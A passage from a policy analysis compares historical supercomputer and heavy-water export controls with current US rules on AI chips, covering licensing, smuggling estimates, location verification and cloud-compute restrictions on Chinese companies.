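The refusal had a larger effect on French industrial policy. In July 1966 the French government launched Plan Calcul, a programme to build up a national computer industry. It merged two French firms, CAE and SEA, into the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII) and founded a computing research institute, IRIA, which opened in January 1967.

Beltran and Griset describe the refusal as one of several causes. Bull had been losing ground to IBM, and the American company General Electric took control of it in 1964. Beltran and Griset date the refusal to May 1966, but French officials were already discussing the new research institute that February. If the refusal came in 1965, it may have influenced those discussions from the start. Either way, the French government, which wanted an independent nuclear force, could now cite the refusal as a case of foreign suppliers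 failing it.

Plan Calcul did not give the weapons designers a French substitute for the machines they had been denied. According to Mounier-Kuhn, it aimed chiefly at medium-sized business computers. The most powerful model with a definite specification, the Iris 80, was meant to match a mid-range IBM machine, and plans for a larger one remained very vague. The new company also relied on American technology when it began. Its 10070 computer was of American origin, according to PATSTEC, a French project that preserves scientific instruments and their history.

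Some of these computers did reach the weapons division. An astronomer who did his military service there in 1980 and 1981 remembers working on an Iris 80, and says the division also had Control Data supercomputers. His recollection was published by LESIA, a laboratory of the Paris Observatory. Fifteen years after Plan Calcul began, the division still had American machines and was probably using them for its heaviest calculations.

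The Mazingarbe plant could make enough heavy water for a reactor within a few years, since the process was known and the product never changed. A French computer industry, by contrast, had to catch up with American companies that brought out faster machines every few years. A seller's refusal therefore has a longer effect when the goods keep improving, but it also gives the buyer's government a reason to fund a rival industry.

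### The CDC 7600

By the mid-1970s, American policy towards the French nuclear force had softened. According to a U.S. State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, Henry Kissinger, then directing American foreign policy, told French officials that "we are sympathetic to your program" because a strong France was in the American interest. But NSAM 294 and the Debré–Fowler arrangement were still in force, and the difference between these written rules and the private assurances led to a dispute over a single computer.

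The weapons division wanted a CDC 7600, the successor to the 6600. The Computer History Museum now holds the first 7600, which had belonged to Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory. According to the museum's *7600 supercomputer section*, the machine's label gives its delivery date as January 1969, its price as $5.1 million and its speed as 36 million operations a second. The 7600 was also already in use in Europe. CERN's *A CDC 7600 and an additional CDC 6400 start production* records that the physics laboratory near Geneva put one into service in March 1972. A list in Amouyal's history, which ends in 1972, suggests that the CEA's civilian side may have had one by then too.

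In 1974 Kissinger told the French that the United States would consider a request for the computer sympathetically, and the Department of Defense indicated there would be no problem. The French then ordered a 7600 through Control Data's French affiliate. That same year, IBM asked the government whether it should pursue French interest in an IBM computer for the same weapons work, and officials advised against it.

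Control Data applied for an export licence in July 1975. Officials at the State and Commerce departments and the energy agency that had taken over the AEC's weapons work were reluctant to grant it, because their only instructions forbade it. IBM had meanwhile heard of the deal, and its vice-chairman confronted the deputy secretary of state. IBM had good reason to be angry, because it had obeyed the rule and lost the business to a competitor that had gone ahead. According to Amouyal, the CEA was for many years IBM's largest customer outside the United States.

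Lodal and Sonnenfeldt set out three ways to allow the sale. The president could end the embargo, but this would be a major change of policy with no obvious justification. He could make an exception for Control Data, but IBM was certain to discover it. Or he could approve one large computer and let the French choose the manufacturer. They preferred the last option because it would answer IBM's complaint. Kissinger initialled his disapproval of their recommendation.

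Other officials wanted something in return, such as a French signature on the test-ban treaty or more caution in French exports of civilian nuclear technology. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt doubted that France wanted one computer enough to agree to either. Meanwhile the French kept asking. The armaments minister, Jean-Laurens Delpech, brought up advanced computers on 7 October 1975, according to *Memorandum for the Record by Helmut Sonnenfeldt, 'Conversation with Delpech'* (1975). Another French official asked about the 7600 on 24 November, according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975).

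By May 1976 Kissinger supported the sale. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, he accepted that the 7600 would be particularly useful for designing warheads and testing them underground. But he argued that the French programme was so advanced that a refusal might slow it somewhat but would not stop it, and that the French could try to combine several less powerful American computers they already had. A refusal would also offend France and might discourage it from cooperating more closely with the American military and from keeping its tests underground.

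Rusk had applied the same test in 1964, but his answer was less definite. Kissinger's case was reasonable, since France had exploded its first hydrogen bomb eight years earlier. But every sale strengthens this kind of argument. The machines that France could combine were American, so earlier exports had reduced the value of a later refusal.

Kissinger recommended making an exception without changing the policy. Control Data or another American supplier could sell the CEA one advanced computer, and officials would tell IBM that they would judge future applications case by case. He hoped the exception would make France more willing to tighten the rules on nuclear exports, especially exports of plants that extract plutonium from used fuel.

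President Ford did not mark a decision on the memo. Another U.S. State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* records what he told the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, in the Oval Office that month. The remaining obstacle Ford mentioned was an internal difficulty over IBM, a matter of fairness between two American companies, but he added, "I have made the decision." In context he almost certainly meant that he had approved the sale. The embargo on the weapons division had lasted about eleven years. The astronomer's memory of Control Data supercomputers at the division in 1980 fits this but does not establish that one of them was the 7600.

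### Raising the speed limits

The advantage that the 7600 offered did not last long either. In September 1982 the CEA started up an American Cray-1S. CEA's *CRAY 1S* gives the machine's power as 160 million floating-point operations a second, more than four times the figure on the first 7600's label, though the two measures are not identical.

In the 1990s American export rules relied heavily on limits on computer speed. Officials rated a computer in millions of theoretical operations a second, calculated from the speed and number of its processors and the length of the numbers they handled. Rules that took effect in 1996 set no speed limit for France and other close allies. For a group of countries that included Russia, China and India, exporters needed a licence to sell a computer rated above 2,000 to a military buyer or above 7,000 to a civilian one. Even the lower limit was about 55 times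 the speed of the 7600 that Ford had to decide on twenty years earlier.

The buyer's identity still mattered. In 1996 the American company Convex applied to sell computers to Russian nuclear-weapons laboratories and offered a security plan to prevent misuse. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*, IBM apparently learned of this from a New York Times editorial and soon filed its own application. The Defense, Energy and State departments and the arms-control agency all voted against the Convex sale, and the government turned both companies down. By refusing both, it avoided the unequal treatment that had angered IBM in 1975.

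The government had to keep raising the speed limits because ordinary computers kept reaching them. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop machine, the Power Mac G4, as powerful enough to fall under export controls. By 2002 the limit for the same group of countries was 190,000, which was 27 times the civilian limit of 1996 and 95 times the military one, and there was no longer a lower limit for military buyers. Without these increases officials would soon have been licensing office equipment, but the increases also released machines that officials had recently thought too powerful for a foreign military. The limits also applied to each computer separately, as the present thresholds for AI chips apply to each chip, so a buyer could link many permitted machines together, much as Kissinger had thought the CEA might do without the 7600.

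## Licensing AI chips and tracing diverted ones

Since October 2022 the United States has controlled AI chips much as it once controlled supercomputers, with a performance threshold and a check on the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, issues the rules and the licences. A company that wants to sell AI chips abroad first checks whether they are powerful enough to be controlled, then whether the destination or the customer makes a licence necessary. If it needs a licence, it has to give BIS evidence about what will happen to the chips.

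### Which chips count

BIS rates a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

Many chips can work with numbers of several lengths, and a chip's TPP is the highest result among them. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. A chip can usually process numbers of half the length twice as fast, so multiplying by the length keeps it from looking twice as powerful when its speed is measured on shorter numbers.

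In October 2023, BIS set the main performance limit for export controls at 4,800. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, is just over it at 4,992. A weaker chip can also be controlled if it has high performance for its silicon area, since a buyer could combine several of them. Controlled chips fall under export category 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090, so a chip remains controlled when installed in a server.

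Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit under the limits. The first controls, which BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) dates to 7 October 2022, covered powerful chips only if they also had very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. The 2023 rules closed this gap by no longer counting connection speed. Nvidia then brought out the H20, which had a TPP of only about 2,400 but had fast memory, which made it good at running models. The US government began requiring licences for it in April 2025. A seller of heavy water could not do this, because heavy water diluted enough to escape a limit would no longer work in a natural-uranium reactor.

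### Which buyers need a licence

The current list of destinations comes from a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence for three groups of countries. Group D:5 covers countries under an American arms embargo, including China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. Groups D:1 and D:4 cover countries that concern American officials because of national security or missile technology, including much of the Middle East.

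The rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because they pose a higher risk of diversion. Chips for American-owned companies in these five countries don't need a licence if the exporter reports the sales. The rule also covers some foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

Suppliers also need a licence to sell chips to any company that has its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever the chips are delivered, so such a company cannot avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in Germany. Suppliers need a licence to sell to other customers if they are on a blacklist called the Entity List. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but it later suspended the change. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User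 Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

Under the suspension, officials have to notice such connections themselves. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund. If this is right, a visit to the address would have raised doubts, just as a call to Jülich would have in the Norwegian case of 1983.

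Sellers also have to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. Under American export law, a seller that is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it, so a company that ignores obvious warning signs can still be liable. By this standard, Norsk Hydro would have had to question Rohstoff-Einfuhr's unusually large order of heavy water.

The Biden administration had also planned to limit quantities. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have introduced worldwide licensing and limited most countries to roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027. The H100 is the H200's predecessor and has the same TPP. The cap resembled the yearly limit for each country on the heavy-water lists. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November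 2026 rule formally repealed it. American rules now control individual sales but, apart from special terms for China, do not limit how many chips a country can accumulate.

### The terms for China

BIS used to refuse nearly all licences for advanced chips to China. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI325X, in exchange for a 25% payment to the government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS now decides case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Both limits are just above the MI325X's figures and well below those of Nvidia's newer chips. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came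 out, so manufacturers cannot design a new one to fit the limits.

The exporter has to certify, with supporting data, that:

- the sale will not delay any American customer's order;
- the total performance of that model sold to China is at most half of what American customers have received since it went on sale;
- no military or intelligence user will have the chips or remote access to them, and nobody will use them for nuclear, chemical, biological or missile work;
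- the buyer has described its physical security and how it screens its own customers;
- the buyer has listed any remote users from China, Russia and six other places;
- a buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on the parameters of models trained on them to anyone the licence does not cover.

The last condition covers a product as well as the input, like the suppliers' claim to plutonium made with their heavy water. On a plain reading, it would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing the parameters of a model it had trained on H200s, unless BIS agreed. It would be hard to enforce against secret copying, because copying a parameter file, unlike removing plutonium from a store, leaves nothing missing.

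Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips to confirm their performance. This prevents an exporter from sending more powerful chips than the licence allows, but does not show what happens to the chips later. BIS promises to check exporters' statements "routinely" by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but sets no schedule for visiting buyers.

In the heavy-water sales the buyer signed the promise, but under the January rule the exporter vouches for the buyer. This gives the exporter a strong reason to be careful, because BIS can punish an American company much more easily than a foreign one. However, the exporter can only pass on what the buyer tells it. The government also earns money from every sale it approves, which gives it an awkward incentive to approve more.

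*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (Institute for Progress, 2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips, but far fewer reached the mainland. The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China also required import licences. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries. Each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

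By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping any, and did not explain why. Those sales cannot account for the whole stockpile, because 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so for BIS's purposes the chips had already reached their destination.

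### Smuggling cases and estimates

A Florida prosecution shows how a small diversion can work. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors alleged that two men set up a fake property company in Tampa to buy Nvidia chips and ship them to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Prosecutors told the court that the scheme sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s.

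The 400 chips had about the processing performance of 126 H100s, too few to train a leading model. A much larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro on charges of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes an earlier deal in which smugglers sent more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. At that price, about $37,500 each, $2.5 billion would buy around 67,000 chips.

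Even a very large buyer can be hard to assess. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). American officials suspect that some of its chips went to China. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that officials noticed suspicious activity in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. Officials later inspected Megaspeed, and the Justice Department took over the investigation. *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026) lists no public charges as of 1 December 2026.

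Court cases show only the smuggling that investigators discovered, so researchers have tried to estimate the total in other ways. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) built a probabilistic model from press reports and other public evidence, and separately looked at sellers' listings. The stock figures that some sellers gave implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. The research group Epoch AI counted chips in indictments and investigative reports, then allowed for undetected smuggling.

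Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags*, by the chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), gives the newest figure and measures restricted chips in China by the electrical power they draw.

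| Estimate | Period and scope | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Smuggled to China in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips; median about 140,000 |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents (90% confidence); median 660,000 |
| Juniewicz | Servers from Malaysia, 2024–2025 | A gap of about $3.2 billion |
| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted Nvidia chips in China, published December 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts |

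These results are broadly compatible. At $37,500 a chip, the Malaysian gap corresponds to about 85,000 chips, a plausible share of Epoch AI's total for one route. If an H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws 1.4 kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts would supply just over a million. This figure is above Epoch AI's median but within its range, and it covers a later period. Two countries often classify or value the same goods differently, which could also produce a trade gap, but a difference of more than six to one is hard to explain that way.

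The smuggling cases documented by Epoch AI alone total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a quarter of the compute that China had bought legally or made itself, which was therefore around 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 35% of China's total compute at the end of 2025, with a range of about 20% to 57%. Grunewald puts the share at almost half, but that figure includes chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely.

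The top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is more than five times the bottom, whereas estimates of Norway's heavy-water sales to France run only from about 100 to 151 tonnes. France bought openly from a government-approved seller, so a record of the total exists even if historians cannot see it, but there is no such record for smuggled chips. The uncertainty matters less for chips than for heavy water, though, because even the lowest estimate means that the licensing system failed to stop a large flow.

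### Following chips after delivery

A researcher at the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after export. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. Officials visit some buyers, as they did at Megaspeed. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted. Such a device can reveal a smuggling route, but only if authorities already suspect the shipment, and only until the smuggler finds the device or unpacks the servers.

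A registry would cover more chips. It would record each chip's serial number, owner and approved location, and owners would have to report any sale or move. If the police found a chip in Shenzhen, they could look up its last registered owner. Heavy water could not be traced this way because it has no serial numbers and mixes with other stocks.

The weakness of a registry is that it contains only what owners report. A front company like the one in Tampa could register its chips, sell them and then keep reporting that it had them, declare them broken, or close down before anyone asked. There are also a great many chips to follow. Epoch AI's median is about 3% of the world's AI compute, which implies a total of some 22 million H100-equivalents. Data-centre owners resell old machines, return faulty ones and go bankrupt. Norway's postwar heavy-water sales to France, by contrast, consisted of five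 contracts with one buyer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes that companies used to have employees accompany chips and account for each sealed crate, which is expensive and open to abuse.

Location checks could test what owners report. The main proposal measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the landmark can calculate a limit on how far away the chip is:

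greatest distance = 200,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2

A chip that answers a landmark within four milliseconds must be within 400 kilometres of it. The nearest part of mainland China is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in mainland China would need at least 20 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore. A smuggler can delay the signal to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up to make the chip seem closer. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the method is harder to fake than GPS. It also argues that developers could add the method through software alone, fairly cheaply.

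The method is much less precise than GPS, as IAPS acknowledges. In northern Vietnam, close to the Chinese border, a short delay might not show which side of the border the chip was on. Congested networks also slow replies, so a chip in the right place can look too far away. A chip that never connects to the internet sends no reply, which could mean that its owner has smuggled it, switched it off or thrown it away. The most serious attack would be to extract the chip's secret key and load it onto a computer in the approved country, so that the computer replies in place of the missing chip.

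Site visits can settle many of these doubts. An inspector can compare serial numbers with the registry and, because the chips are numbered, does not have to examine all of them. Suppose that a data centre has sold 5% of its chips and the inspector picks 60 numbers at random from its list. The chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

The owner cannot replace missing chips with borrowed ones, because their numbers would be wrong, whereas borrowed heavy water would be hard to tell from the original. The calculation assumes that the inspector reads the number from the chip itself, because labels are easy to copy. It also assumes that the owner has not arranged to bring the missing chips back for the day of the inspection. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, therefore argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. Visits also have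 to be repeated, because a chip that is in place today can be moved tomorrow. Hauge's single visit to Israel in 1961 had a similar problem of timing.

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compared these methods with others, such as video inspections and having owners mail in their chips. It recommends timed location checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. These checks become cheaper than visits as the number of chips grows. But CSET warns that they have "significant shortcomings" that policymakers have not considered enough, and expects them mainly to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. This is a reasonable expectation. The two big Norwegian failures of the 1980s began with heavy water that never reached the declared country or did not stay there, and such a check would have raised the alarm within days. It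 would have made no difference at Marcoule, where the buyer was entitled to the water.

### The Chip Security Act

American rules do not yet require location checks, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to add them. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill required chips in categories 3A090 and 4A090 to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A House committee passed an amended version in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which Rehman considers far too long. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also assumes about a year for methods available now, so the deadline is at least realistic.

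The bill leaves the choice of mechanism to the department. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists location signals, inspections of facilities and statements by companies among the options. The choice matters more than the deadline. A company's statement that its chips are where they should be is much like the end-use statement that Rohstoff-Einfuhr signed. If the department accepted such statements alone, the law would add paperwork without telling the department much about where the chips are.

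Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. It was one of three chip-security bills that negotiators might add to the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for the first time for a group of bills to tighten restrictions on chip sales to China, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

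The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers including Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' requests for confirmation. Foster has an interest in the bill, but IAPS and CSET also consider such checks feasible. The association's objection that the requirements are untested is stronger. CSET proposes a trial period in which each company uses its preferred method before BIS decides which to require.

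An article in Tech Policy Press points out a different problem. A chip in a Singapore server has the same location whether an American company or an intermediary with ties to China is using it, so better timing would not help. Location checks could still detect chips that smugglers physically move to China, but this problem is a reason not to rely on them alone.

Foreign buyers may also fear that an American security mechanism would let the US government spy on them or switch off their chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that companies would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It also argues that the mechanism would not let anyone access users' communications,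 unlike the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a backdoor for the government.

This reply answers worries about backdoors more convincingly than worries about data. CSET wants one central body, possibly BIS itself, to know where every chip should be, because information scattered among sellers and resellers is easy to lose. That design would work best against smugglers, but it would reassure buyers less than the one the Fund describes. CSET recommends having an independent operator run the servers, which might be an acceptable compromise.

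The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that location checks could help chipmakers, because BIS could approve more exports if it could detect diversion afterwards. This might matter in Malaysia or Thailand, where officials worry mostly about chips being diverted to China. It would matter much less for sales to China itself, where the main question is what the approved buyer does with the chips.

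### Chinese-made chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued for years against giving up the Chinese market. In April 2026 he called doing so "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The worry is that customers who cannot buy American chips will fund the development of Chinese ones. Market figures lend this some support. Mills reports that Nvidia's share of China's AI server market fell from roughly 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, while Chinese manufacturers reached 41%. France reacted similarly when it was refused a supercomputer, by launching Plan Calcul.

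But the events of 2026 suggest that renewed sales would not have reversed the trend. Early that year, Tang and Tran (2026) concluded in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that H200 sales would help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term but would not change China's effort to make its own chips. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports later that year support this conclusion. China's effort continued after the controls were lifted, although the controls may have started or accelerated it.

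China is giving up a lot of computing power in the meantime. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best chip at the beginning of 2026, had about 60% of the performance of an H100. Estimates of Huawei's 2026 output average around 390,000 H200-equivalents, so the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong equaled about a year and a half of its production. The CEA never made a comparable sacrifice for heavy water, and kept taking Norwegian deliveries until 1970, more than two years after its own plant opened.

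The United States is also trying to limit China's production of substitutes. BIS said its October 2023 rules were meant to restrict both China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make them. China cannot freely buy the most advanced Western chipmaking machines, which limits the number and quality of chips it can produce. Chinese designers might instead order chips from a foreign factory, as Huawei is thought to have done through intermediaries in Taiwan. Factories must therefore presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they have approved grounds not to, and the November 2026 rule leaves designers from restricted countries fewer ways to overcome this presumption.

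Chips made in China are not covered by a buyer's promises to an American seller, and they would not appear in an American registry or be subject to its location checks. They also make substitution possible. A Chinese company could keep its licensed H200s on civilian work, as the licence requires, and free its Huawei chips for a military customer. American inspectors could then find every H200 in place and in civilian use, even though the sale had helped the military project, much as American heavy water may have helped the French tritium programme.

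## Controlling computing power rented through the cloud

A Chinese company can also use American AI chips by renting time on them in another country. Until November 2026 this was generally legal even if the company could not have bought the same chips. The licence requirement for chips sold to Chinese-owned companies abroad dates from November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), but it did not cover renting. A Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, could not buy the chips without a licence but could rent them from a nearby data centre.

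The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to BIS's own reading of the law. In an advisory opinion of January 2009, which it reaffirmed in 2014, BIS concluded that export rules did not apply to computing capacity supplied through a cloud. An export took place when goods or software left the country, or when someone abroad could download the software, and a customer who only used a distant machine received no goods or software. This was a reasonable reading of rules written for goods, but each new restriction on chips gave Chinese companies another reason to rent computing power.

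### The November 2026 rule

The rule of 19 November 2026 closed much of the gap and also added five countries to the chip-licensing list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aims to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. It also states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. BIS must therefore enforce a complicated rule that other officials designed.

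The rule restricts the supply of chips, but BIS still does not license the rental itself. As Morrison Foerster explains, a supplier needs a licence to export controlled chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States.

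A data centre might not take on such customers until after the chips arrive. In that case, BIS requires whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, to get a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. Norway had no such control over India in the 1980s, because only the West German and Romanian buyers had signed the promises it required.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Since an H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, the threshold is

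12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s.

At the speeds assumed earlier, 760 such chips would need about seven and a half months for a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run ten times as large would take more than six years. The threshold therefore allows much ordinary business but not the training of a leading model in a reasonable time. However, TPP measures chip speed, so the rule limits how many chips a customer can use at once but not how long it can rent them.

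The count covers one data centre and any "linked" ones, which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. It is less clear whether the compute rented by different Chinese customers at one site is added together. Morrison Foerster describes a limit on compute for "companies" from the listed countries, and advises operators with several sites to consider separating those customers' compute from everyone else's. But BIS's background section refers at one point to compute for "an entity". If each customer had its own limit, ten unrelated Chinese companies could together rent 7,600 H200s in one building without a licence.

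BIS will review applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

This wording points to a weakness, because many of the chips in these data centres arrived before the rule existed, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable. BIS's surest sanction is to refuse an operator more chips, which is still a serious threat because an operator that cannot replace its ageing chips will lose its customers.

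### The identification rule and the bill in Congress

The rule does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because those chips never leave the United States. The Commerce Department had earlier proposed, in January 2024, that American cloud providers and foreign companies reselling their services verify the identity and owners of foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

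The identity checks were based on an order President Trump signed in January 2021. The reporting requirement was based on an October 2023 order by President Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The department does not appear to have issued a final version of the rule. Overseas data centres may therefore have stricter duties to identify their Chinese customers than data centres in the United States do.

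Congress could remove the difference by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025. The bill would extend export controls to remote access itself, so BIS would no longer have to regulate the service through the chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported on 16 November that the bill had passed the House. It still needed the Senate's approval. The November rule makes the bill less urgent, but a law would be harder for a later administration to reverse and would give BIS firmer legal authority.

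### Moonshot's overseas computing power

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, rents the compute it uses for training and prefers overseas providers, according to a summary of Reuters reporting by Faisal (2026), *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter said the company expected that interval to grow to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas compute.

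If the time between models depended only on compute, its doubling would mean about half of Moonshot's compute was abroad. The real share could be quite different, because research and testing also take time and Moonshot might find other chips in China. The forecast also assumes a complete loss of access, but the rule allows rentals below the threshold and lets BIS approve larger ones. So a year between models is closer to a bad case than to the expected effect.

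A delay at Z.AI, another Chinese developer, shows how hard it will be to measure the rule's effect. Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date. One source partly blamed American companies' safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. The source also said the computing restrictions could push the release into 2027. If GLM-5.5 appears in March, nobody outside the company will be able to tell how much of the delay the rule caused.

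The delays are shorter than the three to four years France would have needed to replace Norway's last 75 tonnes of heavy water. But a year's delay matters more in AI, because competitors would release several better models in that time.

### Checking a customer

A cloud provider that wants to comply must first establish who the customer is. It can ask for registration papers, the names of the people who control the account and the source of the payments. BIS published a list of checks in May 2025, mainly for chip exporters. Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* reports that the list begins with the customer's date of incorporation and ownership structure. The date is useful because a company founded last month seldom has a legitimate need for thousands of chips. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* notes that the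 guidance also expected exporters to evaluate cloud providers, so a chip seller should ask a new data centre who will rent from it.

The next issue is ownership, because the rule depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. The customer named on the contract may be several steps removed from the company that uses the chips. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The owner of such a building might know only its tenant. Because the rule covers compute provided indirectly, checking the tenant's nationality is not enough, and someone also has to ask whom the tenant works for.

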